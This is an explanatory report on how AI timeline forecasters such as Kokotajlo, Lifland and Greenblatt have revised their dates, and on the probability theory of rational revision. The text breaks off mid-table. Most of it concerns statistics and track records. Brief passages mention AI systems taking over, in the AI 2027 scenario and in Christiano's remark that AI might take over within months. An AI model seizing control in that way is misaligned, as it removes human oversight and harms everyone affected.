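# How AI forecasters revise their timelines: insiders, critics and track records

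## What a timeline forecast says and what counts as changing it

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability, such as writing all of a company's software or outperforming top human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Researchers, company executives, forecasting groups and bloggers publish these forecasts and revise them often, sometimes by years within a few months. Strictly, a forecast is a probability distribution over dates, with some chance of arrival by the end of 2027, a larger chance by 2030, and some chance of arrival in the far future or never. News coverage usually reports one year from that distribution, and much of the confusion about who has changed their mind comes from which year the reporter picked.

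Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known case. He joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over improving AI and progress accelerates dramatically (an "intelligence explosion") during 2027. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that he had moved the date later. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

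Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, reviewed that month's coverage in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared 2027, the single year the authors thought most likely in April 2025, with a different kind of estimate, the date the group's new computer model gives when every input is set to its middle value. They also mistook the default display on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, although a note in the corner of the page explained that it used Lifland's inputs. Lifland's own median for AGI (artificial general intelligence) was January 2035 at the time, about four years later than Kokotajlo's.

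The papers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast moved later. According to the project's own record, his median forecast for AGI was 2028 in April 2025, and by January 2026 it was December 2030. The project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so the forecast moved by just under two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 instead overstates the change by a year.

The reporters also had some excuse. Lifland conceded that the project had not shown its old medians or its new mode very prominently. He recalled on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario had begun close to Kokotajlo's median. The text was not updated when that median moved. Scott Alexander, another co-author, explained why at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, but that 2027 was still his most likely year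 and "it would be annoying to change". Readers of the scenario alone had less information. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) now clarifies near the top that 2027 was the mode, but that note dates from 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

### Median, mode and the long right tail

The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, and the mode is the single most likely year. The two can differ within one forecast. Suppose, as an invented example, that somebody in April 2025 gave 4% to the rest of that year, 14% to 2026, 20% to 2027 and 15% to 2028, and spread the other 47% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2028 because the running total only passes 50% during that year.

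A forecaster's 10th percentile is the date by which they give the event a 10% chance of having happened, and their 90th is the date by which they give it a 90% chance. On 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* their percentiles for a milestone they call Automated Coder (AC). An AI system reaches this milestone when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

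| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The three colleagues' forecasts are within five months of each other at the early end, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's are forty years apart at the late end. Lifland gives a one in ten chance that AC arrives after October 2070 or never, which the medians alone would not show.

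All three distributions have a long right tail, meaning that the late dates stretch out much further than the early ones. One reason is that nothing can now arrive in the past. The other is how errors in a growth rate turn into errors in a date, which the simplest model in the August update illustrates. The model runs on uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work (2x means twice as fast), and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a present coding uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x when AC arrives. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. If the doubling time were two and a half months instead, AC would come roughly 11 months sooner, and if it were ten months, AC would come 21 months later. An error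 of a factor of two thus moves the date about twice as far on the slow side, and an error of a factor of four widens the gap further.

Growth in computing power and human research labour also slows the further out one projects, according to an exchange on the AI Futures Project's blog, so a milestone not reached during the years of fast growth may take much longer to arrive. Halstead also lengthened the tail of his forecast by hand. His model gave 70% for AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which felt too confident to him, so he cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

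The project's earlier method tied AC to a different measurement, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes these figures, usually at 50% or 80%. A four-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself runs. Nobody knows which horizon would correspond to AC, which is one reason the project now gives uplift more weight. Ramez Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR's tasks have answers that a machine can check, and he argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on messy real research work are much shorter.

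### How the date moves when the belief does not

Switching milestones is the easiest way to make an unchanged forecast look revised. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) switched its headline milestone from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had simultaneously given even odds of AC by November 2027 and even odds of SAR before 2029. A reporter who quoted the first forecast in one article and the second in the next would wrongly suggest that his timeline had slipped by about a year.

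A higher milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the project means by AGI. In November all the authors thought SAR likely to arrive in 2027, but they gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so "AGI in 2027" is not a fair summary of their view. Some of the disagreement between forecasters is about the gap between these two milestones. The November revision rested mainly on a METR investigation, which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report bears on the automation of AI research and not on the step from there to expert performance in other fields, which may depend on things like collecting data in those fields. Someone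 who fully accepts the report could move their SAR date by years without changing their TED-AI date.

The word "timelines" makes this sort of slippage easy. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi lists half a dozen things people measure with it, including the arrival of the first system with some given ability, the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome), and the death of everyone. Newspapers add to the confusion. The Turkish daily Sözcü announced in the headline of *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* that "it" would begin in 2028, but in the interview, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence about a 50% chance by 2029. The article mentions 2028 only as the start of a wave of mass unemployment.

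The dates in a scenario are not a forecast either. In November Lifland and colleagues wrote that, if METR was right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. The summary line of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, misreported this as a SAR forecast that had moved forward by five months, although the body of the article had it right. Lifland, as quoted by Zvi, had actually moved his SAR median much further, from about 2030 to 2027.

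A switch between statistics can be harder to notice than the mix-up of January 2026. The AI Futures Project runs its model many times with randomly drawn inputs, and the headline forecast could be the median of those runs. It could also be the result of a single run with every input set to its own median. The project warns that the two results can differ significantly, even though both descriptions include the word "median" and both results come from the same person's inputs.

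Until August 2026, readers could not tell whether the project's dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. The supplementary materials implied that they did, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this" and that some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided to make their future forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, because they thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

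That makes them conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a particular party wins the next election, an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Adding or removing a condition can easily shift a median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of AC by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown big enough to push AC past that date. The unconditional chance of AC by the end of 2028 is then 0.75 × 0.60 = 45%. The conditional median falls before the end of 2028 and the unconditional median falls after it, although both come from the same beliefs.

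A real revision requires the old and new forecasts to come from the same person and use the same milestone, statistic and condition. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's AC median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, which comes close, though the condition was still vague. A real revision can also come from more thinking alone, without any news. One commenter under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked harder at their own numbers and reported being close to Lifland on both AC and TED-AI.

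### Whose opinion is in the number

An independent impression is what a forecaster would believe from their own reading of the evidence, giving no weight to other people's conclusions. An all-things-considered view is the final estimate, after allowing for errors in the model and for other people's beliefs. The AI Futures Project uses the second term mainly for adjustments on top of its models, and *AI Futures Model* (2025) says these rest partly on intuition. In August Kokotajlo set his own AC date one month earlier than his model's. Lifland set his later than his model's, to allow for mistakes that nobody has found yet. He had also done this in 2025, when the model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger coding milestone and he gave 2030, which he now thinks looks like the better guess.

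Deference means moving an estimate towards another person's because that person holds it. The August forecast documents a case. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied that uplift minus one was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, who thought the doubling took longer. In the simple model above, using 3.6 months instead would bring AC about six months earlier, from May 2028 to around November 2027. Deferring to well-informed colleagues can be sensible, but it means an outsider should not count Kokotajlo's and Lifland's agreement about uplift as two separate readings of the evidence.

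### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should occur. The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores are averaged across forecasts, and lower is better. Kokotajlo's 10% for AC by January 2027 will score (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if no AC has arrived by then, and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if one has. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

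We learn very little from one question, because an event with a 10% chance should sometimes happen. The condition adopted in August also makes scoring harder. Prediction markets must refund traders when a question's condition isn't met, and similarly, a forecast that assumes full speed can't be scored cleanly if somebody slows down.

### Insiders and critics

In this report, an insider is someone who works at a company developing frontier AI and can see its unpublished models, results or plans. That access matters because the best models may stay unreleased for some time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the recent acceleration shows up only when one counts internal models along with public ones. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI insider.

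METR's staff are a borderline case because they see what Anthropic's insiders see without being employees. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the November report, and according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the company has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. But Anthropic decides whether they get access, and it redacted the most important evidence before the report came out.

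A critic is anyone who publishes an argument that a forecast, or the method behind it, is wrong. Critics can be insiders, and they need not think AI is further off. Naam and Tadepalli both argue for slower progress than the AI Futures Project expects, though Tadepalli had first written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. Zvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the project does, but he also thinks that most of the people who revised their dates in November had the evidence to do so months earlier.

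## How leading forecasters' dates have moved since 2018

In January 2026, while correcting that month's newspaper stories, Lifland compiled one of the fullest records of how a forecaster's dates have moved. His log for the AI Futures Project lists his own AGI medians and Kokotajlo's, which go back to 2018, with whatever reason he could find for each change. He treats them all as forecasts of TED-AI, although several of the older ones were about something slightly different.

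### Kokotajlo's medians

| Date of forecast | AGI median | Reason in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | None |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | None |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | He had joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic; a slowdown in pretraining |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
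| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None |

In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040 on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. By early 2020 he had raised this to 40%. Years later, Lifland converted these figures into medians of 2070 and 2050, which Kokotajlo himself never stated, with a "maybe" each time. Such a conversion depends heavily on how the chance of arrival is assumed to change over time. If it were the same every year, 30% over 22 years would put the median around 2061 and 40% over 20 years would put it around 2047. The twenty-year drop between Lifland's medians reflects a rise of ten percentage points in Kokotajlo's stated forecast.

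The fall from 2050 to 2030 later in 2020 is just as large, but it mixes two milestones. The 2030 figure, from November, was his 50% date for the point of no return, which could come before AGI. His timelines were certainly short by then or soon after, because he later recalled a median of about 2029 for August 2021. The log includes no explanation for this change, the largest in it. GPT-3 came out that summer and may have contributed, but that is a guess.

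The OpenAI entry is also less certain than it looks. According to one quotation, Kokotajlo joined the company in early 2022 with a 2029 median, but Lifland's own note has Kokotajlo joining in late 2022 and dropping to 2027. If the earlier date is right, he spent most of a year at OpenAI before his median moved. The passage Lifland quotes for December 2022 mentions only that Kokotajlo's timelines had "shortened somewhat". The 2027 figure comes from February 2025, when Kokotajlo wrote that his median had been 2027 since 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so someone outside the company might also have revised their timelines around then.

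From late 2023 onwards the log is much more reliable, because Lifland could quote what Kokotajlo wrote at the time. Even then, the stated reason for a change may not be the real one. In February 2025 Kokotajlo said he had moved his date to 2028 mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's argument, which estimates when AI systems will max out a benchmark and then adds time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. He added that the argument probably convinced him because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown". Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text, and the returns from scaling it up had seemed to be falling.

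In December 2022, Kokotajlo's median date was about four and a half years away. By January 2025 it was two and a half years away, because he hadn't changed it. A year later it was almost five years away, slightly further off than it had been three years earlier.

### Lifland's medians

| Date of forecast | AGI median | Reason in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Similar to Holden Karnofsky's view; he assumed that people in AI lean towards short timelines |
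| July 2022 | 2050 | He had underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets exactly; probably GPT-4 and perhaps Ajeya Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | He forgets; partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of his own model; better scores than he expected on the benchmark RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model gave still earlier dates |
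| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the new AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | None |

In 2021 Lifland roughly agreed with Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker on AI risk, who had published estimates of a bit more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. This is also a recollection, since the quotation in the log begins with "Before". It puts Lifland's median about 31 years later than Kokotajlo's in 2021. By April 2025 the gap had narrowed to three years, nearly all because Lifland had moved his date earlier.

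His revisions in January and mid-2024 together took 15 years off his median, but he is open about remembering little and can't firmly explain either. Anyone studying whether short timelines spread through evidence or through social influence has to rely on this incomplete account.

From December 2024 his reasons became more precise, but many of them concerned a model that he helped to build. Building a model can teach its author what their assumptions imply, but it isn't an observation of the world, and correcting an equation can move the date without any AI news. He also didn't adopt the model's dates unchanged. In April 2025 he gave 2031 for AGI by adding a year to his own 2030 date for the coding milestone, which was already later than the model's.

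In January 2026 he set his AC median about a year and a half later than the new model's and his AGI median about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model was too slow after AC because it left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. The two adjustments apply to different stretches of the forecast, so they don't cancel out, and someone who saw only his AGI date would not know that he had also moved the AC date later.

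The last row of his table may not show a real change in his forecast. His chart places November's "2035", given without a month, at the middle of the year and "January 2035" at the start, so the date appears to have moved half a year earlier.

### Why dates moved later in 2025

Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 the day after a conversation with Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He recommended Greenblatt's written take, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and "directionally" agreed with it. The take is unusually easy to follow because Greenblatt gave his probabilities of full automation of AI research and development by two fixed dates, before and after his update.

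| Full automation of AI R&D by | His view at the start of 2025 | His view in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | about 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

He moved ten percentage points of probability out of the years before 2029, putting half in the following four years and half in later years. Reporting only his median would have shown a slight delay and missed that he had nearly halved the chance of a very early arrival.

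He had begun the year thinking that progress might be very fast, because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and starting much larger training runs. He would have counted a time horizon of eight hours at 50% reliability by August as very fast progress. Instead, the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. A single jump with OpenAI's o3 model might have accounted for the speedup.

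He started by estimating when AI could do tasks that take a skilled person a month. He expected the length of tasks AI could complete to double about every 170 days, which would bring 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave this about a 25% chance. He then allowed roughly two years until AI could do all research engineering, and another three to eighteen months until it could do all AI research. Simply adding these periods gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits the 45% chance he gave for the start of 2033.

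Greenblatt saw a case for raising, rather than lowering, the chance of full automation by 2033. A year of steady, fairly quick progress is evidence against an explosion next year, but also against AI hitting a ceiling soon after GPT-4. In the end, he judged that the absence of unusually fast progress outweighed the evidence against a ceiling.

A reader objected that Greenblatt was making too much of one release, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied in the comments at Redwood Research (2025) that most of his update didn't come from GPT-5, and that the launch had only prompted him to write up the year's developments. This is a good reason not to infer a revision's cause from its date, even when it is published the week after a big release.

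Greenblatt and Kokotajlo still disagreed after their talk. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that the horizon's growth would speed up sharply before it reached month-long tasks, while Greenblatt gave 10–15%. Greenblatt also expected a larger gap between doing well on month-long benchmark tasks and doing the whole job of a research engineer.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a living, had lengthened his timelines because of his own experience with language models. He wrote in June (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to help with his show, on jobs like tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated them five out of ten. The models didn't improve with feedback the way his human editors did. He thought that if all AI progress stopped that day, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

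Patel put even odds on an AI doing his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on an AI learning on the job as well as a human, in any white-collar role, by 2032. Kokotajlo replied that they hardly differed about the taxes. He expected on-the-job learning by the end of 2028 because he thought AI would be speeding up AI research by then, so ideas that feel seven years away would arrive within months. Their whole disagreement was over what happens after the coding milestone. Greenblatt's median for things "going crazy" was about 2032.

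Patel also expected the annual chance of AGI to drop after 2030, because companies cannot keep quadrupling their training compute every year. On this view, if AGI does not arrive during the current build-out, it may arrive a decade later.

### The reversal of early 2026

By April the direction had changed. The AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, and their TED-AI medians came forward by about a year and a half as well. The forecasters listed four reasons:

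- They switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements, in which the trend was faster.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of the horizon's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon that he thought AC would require from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

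These overlap a good deal, since the new measurements and the new models are also why they shortened the doubling time. The lower requirement is different because it changes the threshold that has to be reached.

A rough calculation suggests that around a third of Kokotajlo's move came from his impression of a single model, which led him to cut the requirement from three years to one. At the start of 2026, his old median of late 2029 was about 46 months off, or 8.4 doublings at the old rate of one every 5.5 months. Cutting the requirement removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings. The remaining 6.8 take 27 months at the new rate, which gives April 2028, close to his new median. With the old requirement, the date would have been about six months later. The calculation is rough because the project's full model doesn't hold the doubling time fixed. Lifland didn't change his requirement. The same calculation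 for him gives about the start of 2031, so the faster doubling time explains most of his move, and something else, perhaps the new data points, explains the rest.

The forecasters also cited other evidence. Annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had passed $2.5 billion nine months after release. Events were moving at roughly 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which would put AC in 2028. Some company researchers they respected kept saying that automated AI research was close, and the forecasters gave this a little weight.

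Many other forecasters moved their dates in the same direction. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, charts fifteen forecasts for the date when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Thirteen are from individuals, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The other two are from the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself.

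| Period | Direction of most revisions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Earlier | A few, including Tamay Besiroglu |
| During 2025 | Later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Peter Wildeford and Metaculus | Benjamin Todd moved earlier |
| January to April 2026 | Earlier | None among those who revised |

The last row is weaker evidence than it seems. It covers only people who published a new date in those months, so it leaves out anyone who looked at the same evidence and kept their old date. Several of the fifteen also work together or talk often, so their revisions represent considerably fewer than fifteen independent opinions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027* together, and Jurkovic developed its timeline argument with Lifland.

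FutureSearch's chart includes only people who have published at least two precise forecasts with a range around each. Its author notes that most famous people in AI do not do this, and prefers those who do because he thinks they have the best track records. They may, but people who think AGI is fifty years off have little reason to publish a new estimate every quarter, so the chart probably leans towards those who find the subject urgent. FutureSearch also rounds the forecasts to four dates and concedes that its definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the people included.

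Including Besiroglu and Ege Erdil is useful because both have held much longer timelines than the AI Futures Project. Besiroglu is also the named exception to the early shift towards shorter dates, so the chart includes some disagreement. Todd moved his dates earlier while nearly everyone else moved theirs later. Even so, he concluded in October 2026 that his March 2025 forecasts had been too slow (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

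Metaculus combines forecasts from a wider group, but its median can move when different people take part as well as when forecasters change their minds. Its questions also set very different thresholds. On 26 July 2026, the medians on Metaculus's list of AGI questions were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In 2020, Lifland's forecast on the site for weakly general AI was 2041.

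Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent the winter explaining why timelines were getting longer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) called the result perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Between January and July his own timelines shortened by about a year, which he thought was fairly typical of the people he reads. In January he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he would have been shocked only if it came in 2026, and he thought 2028 was plausible.

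Wiblin's reasons only partly match the AI Futures Project's. METR's time horizon was doubling every four months, which changed Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts a lot because they had assumed 5.5 months, but Wiblin had already expected that pace. He changed his forecast because useful AI agents arrived about a year early, AI companies' revenue grew, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its work, its Mythos model showed a jump in ability, and there was evidence that running models for longer was less expensive than he had believed. He weighed these developments against AI's continued poor performance at messy jobs. For example, an AI manager running a café in Stockholm had taken its bank balance from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin still saw a very real chance that the transition would take until the mid-2030s.

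He also quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher then working for the US government. In March Christiano wrote that "we are now around the 90th percentile of my AI timelines from 2021", presumably meaning that progress was faster than in 90% of the futures he had considered. He added that timelines of one to four years fitted existing trends. Reporting a revision this way is helpful because it compares the present with his earlier expectations without requiring a new date.

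### August to December 2026

Forecasts changed less over the summer. In August, Lifland and colleagues said their timelines were only slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AC medians had each moved about half a year earlier since April. The group adopted its no-slowdown condition in the same update, so part of that shift may reflect a change in what they were forecasting rather than in how fast they thought AI was progressing.

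The extra confidence came from three methods giving similar dates for AC. The AI Futures Project now used coding uplift and AI companies' revenue as well as time horizons. The same few people supplied the inputs to all three methods, so the dates could agree without being right. Kokotajlo said that he had only guessed the inputs, without working out the answers in his head. But Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs, and the forecasters admitted that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

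Less than three months later, this confidence looked misplaced. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report behind that month's revisions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the central measurement was that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was less precise, and it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

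Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Within a week, they were all forecasting SAR for 2027.

They reached that year by several methods. A simple projection of AI's research taste (its skill at choosing which experiments to run) gave July or September 2027, assuming the recent pace continued. Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending the speed-up that staff reported gave mid-2028. The earliest answer, February 2027, came from taking the old model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The model had treated those futures as improbable, so this method works only if the model was wrong about how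 likely they were but right about what happens in them. Its authors hadn't settled why it had failed. Most of the other methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The authors' estimates of the probability of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Anyone at the top of that range has a median of 2027 or earlier, as Kokotajlo did from 2022 until early 2025. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the group's members moved their dates years later and then years back, so a reader who compared only those two months might think they had never changed their minds.

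The same report surprised people who had been more cautious. Zvi noted that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had given some warning by publishing an estimate of at least 1.5 times with its Opus 5.5 model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained that naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. Patel, who had lengthened his timelines the year before, now shortened them, and Christiano told him in an interview that AI might take over within six to twelve months, as Zvi recounts.

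Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, still said in December that the report had changed experts' minds. As she noted, the redactions covered most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI, so forecasters who changed their dates because of that figure were trusting METR's interpretation of evidence they couldn't check.

Naam moved in the opposite direction in November. He found that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could finish at 80% reliability had grown far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extended METR trend would predict. He used little Anthropic data because the company had released nothing as detailed. Naam, the most specific critic of the forecasters who shortened their timelines that month, was thus relying on evidence from two companies, neither of which was the one they mainly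 relied on.

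## What probability theory requires of a revision

Every recorded change in Kokotajlo's AGI median between 2018 and 2022 moved it earlier, and every change during 2025 moved it later. Runs like these raise the suspicion that a forecaster is revising too slowly, taking several steps to abandon a view they should have dropped at once. Probability theory can express this suspicion precisely for probabilities, but the result applies only loosely to median dates. Confirming the suspicion would also take far more forecasts than any one person has published about AI.

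### Why nobody should be able to predict their own next revision

Take one question with a fixed deadline, such as whether Automated Coder (AC) arrives by the end of 2028. Let X be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A rational forecaster's probability today, p₀, is the expected value of X given what they know today. Next month they will know more, and their new probability, p₁, will be the expected value of X given that larger stock of knowledge. They can't know p₁ yet, but they can work out its expected value by averaging over everything they might learn. The law of iterated expectations says that this average is the expectation they already hold:

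E[p₁ | today] = E[ E[X | next month] | today ] = E[X | today] = p₀

A forecaster's current probability should equal their expected future probability. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Suppose a forecaster is at 40% before METR publishes a report, and thinks there is a one in four chance that the report will be dramatic enough to raise their probability to 70%. A dull report must then lower it to 30%, because 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40. If they planned to stay at 40% after a dull report, their expected future probability would be 47.5%, and they should say 47.5% now. This mistake is easy to make because a dull report doesn't feel like news.

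A forecaster who can predict the average direction of their next revision should make that revision today. For example, someone who says "I'm at 30%, but I expect to be at 50% by Christmas" is contradicting themselves.

The property doesn't limit the size of a revision or make rises and falls equally likely. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), by the economists Augenblick and Rabin, illustrates this with a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe first. If he has a 50% chance of getting through the last hundred days without one, a rational observer's probability that he will win rises slightly after each quiet day and would drop to zero after a gaffe. Half the time, the observer revises upwards a hundred times in a row without making an error. This is consistent with the property because, each day, the small chance of a large fall balances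 the likely small rise.

### Nordhaus's test

If nobody can predict the direction of a rational revision, earlier revisions can't predict it. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, William Nordhaus (1987) tested this by checking whether successive revisions to forecasts of the same quantity were correlated. The correlation should be zero for an efficient forecaster, meaning one who uses all the information available at the time. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation, which means that forecasters who had just raised a number tended to raise it again.

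*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 adjustments by four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. It concluded that news entered the forecasts slowly. The pattern also fitted forecasters who dislike large, sudden changes because these look inconsistent.

A related test compares each revision with the error that remains after it. Suppose that whenever a forecaster raises a growth forecast by one point, growth turns out on average half a point higher than the new forecast. The forecaster should have raised it by one and a half points. If growth turns out lower than the new forecast on average, the increases were too large. In *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014) ran this test on the US Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of growth, unemployment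 and inflation up to 2008. They found several significant cases of revisions that were too large and none of revisions that were too small. They also cite research on growth forecasts for the G7 countries, where forecasters often overreacted to news at long range and underreacted at middle range. Forecasters therefore don't always revise too little, despite Nordhaus's striking 50 out of 51.

These tests can also mislead when applied to a group average such as the Metaculus median. Some members read the news today and others next week, so the average can drift in one direction for a while even if every member responds perfectly to what they have read.

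### How much a forecaster should move

Augenblick and Rabin's own test compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero once the answer is known. Over any period, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty, so people who change their minds a lot should, on average, be learning a lot.

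The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to p′, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The martingale property makes the expected value of p′ equal to p, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when a forecaster above 50% moves down or one below 50% moves up, so the test can detect a forecaster who keeps drifting back towards 50%, because the average will then be positive.

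Here is the calculation for a forecaster who starts at 0.5, moves to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, and then sees the event happen.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
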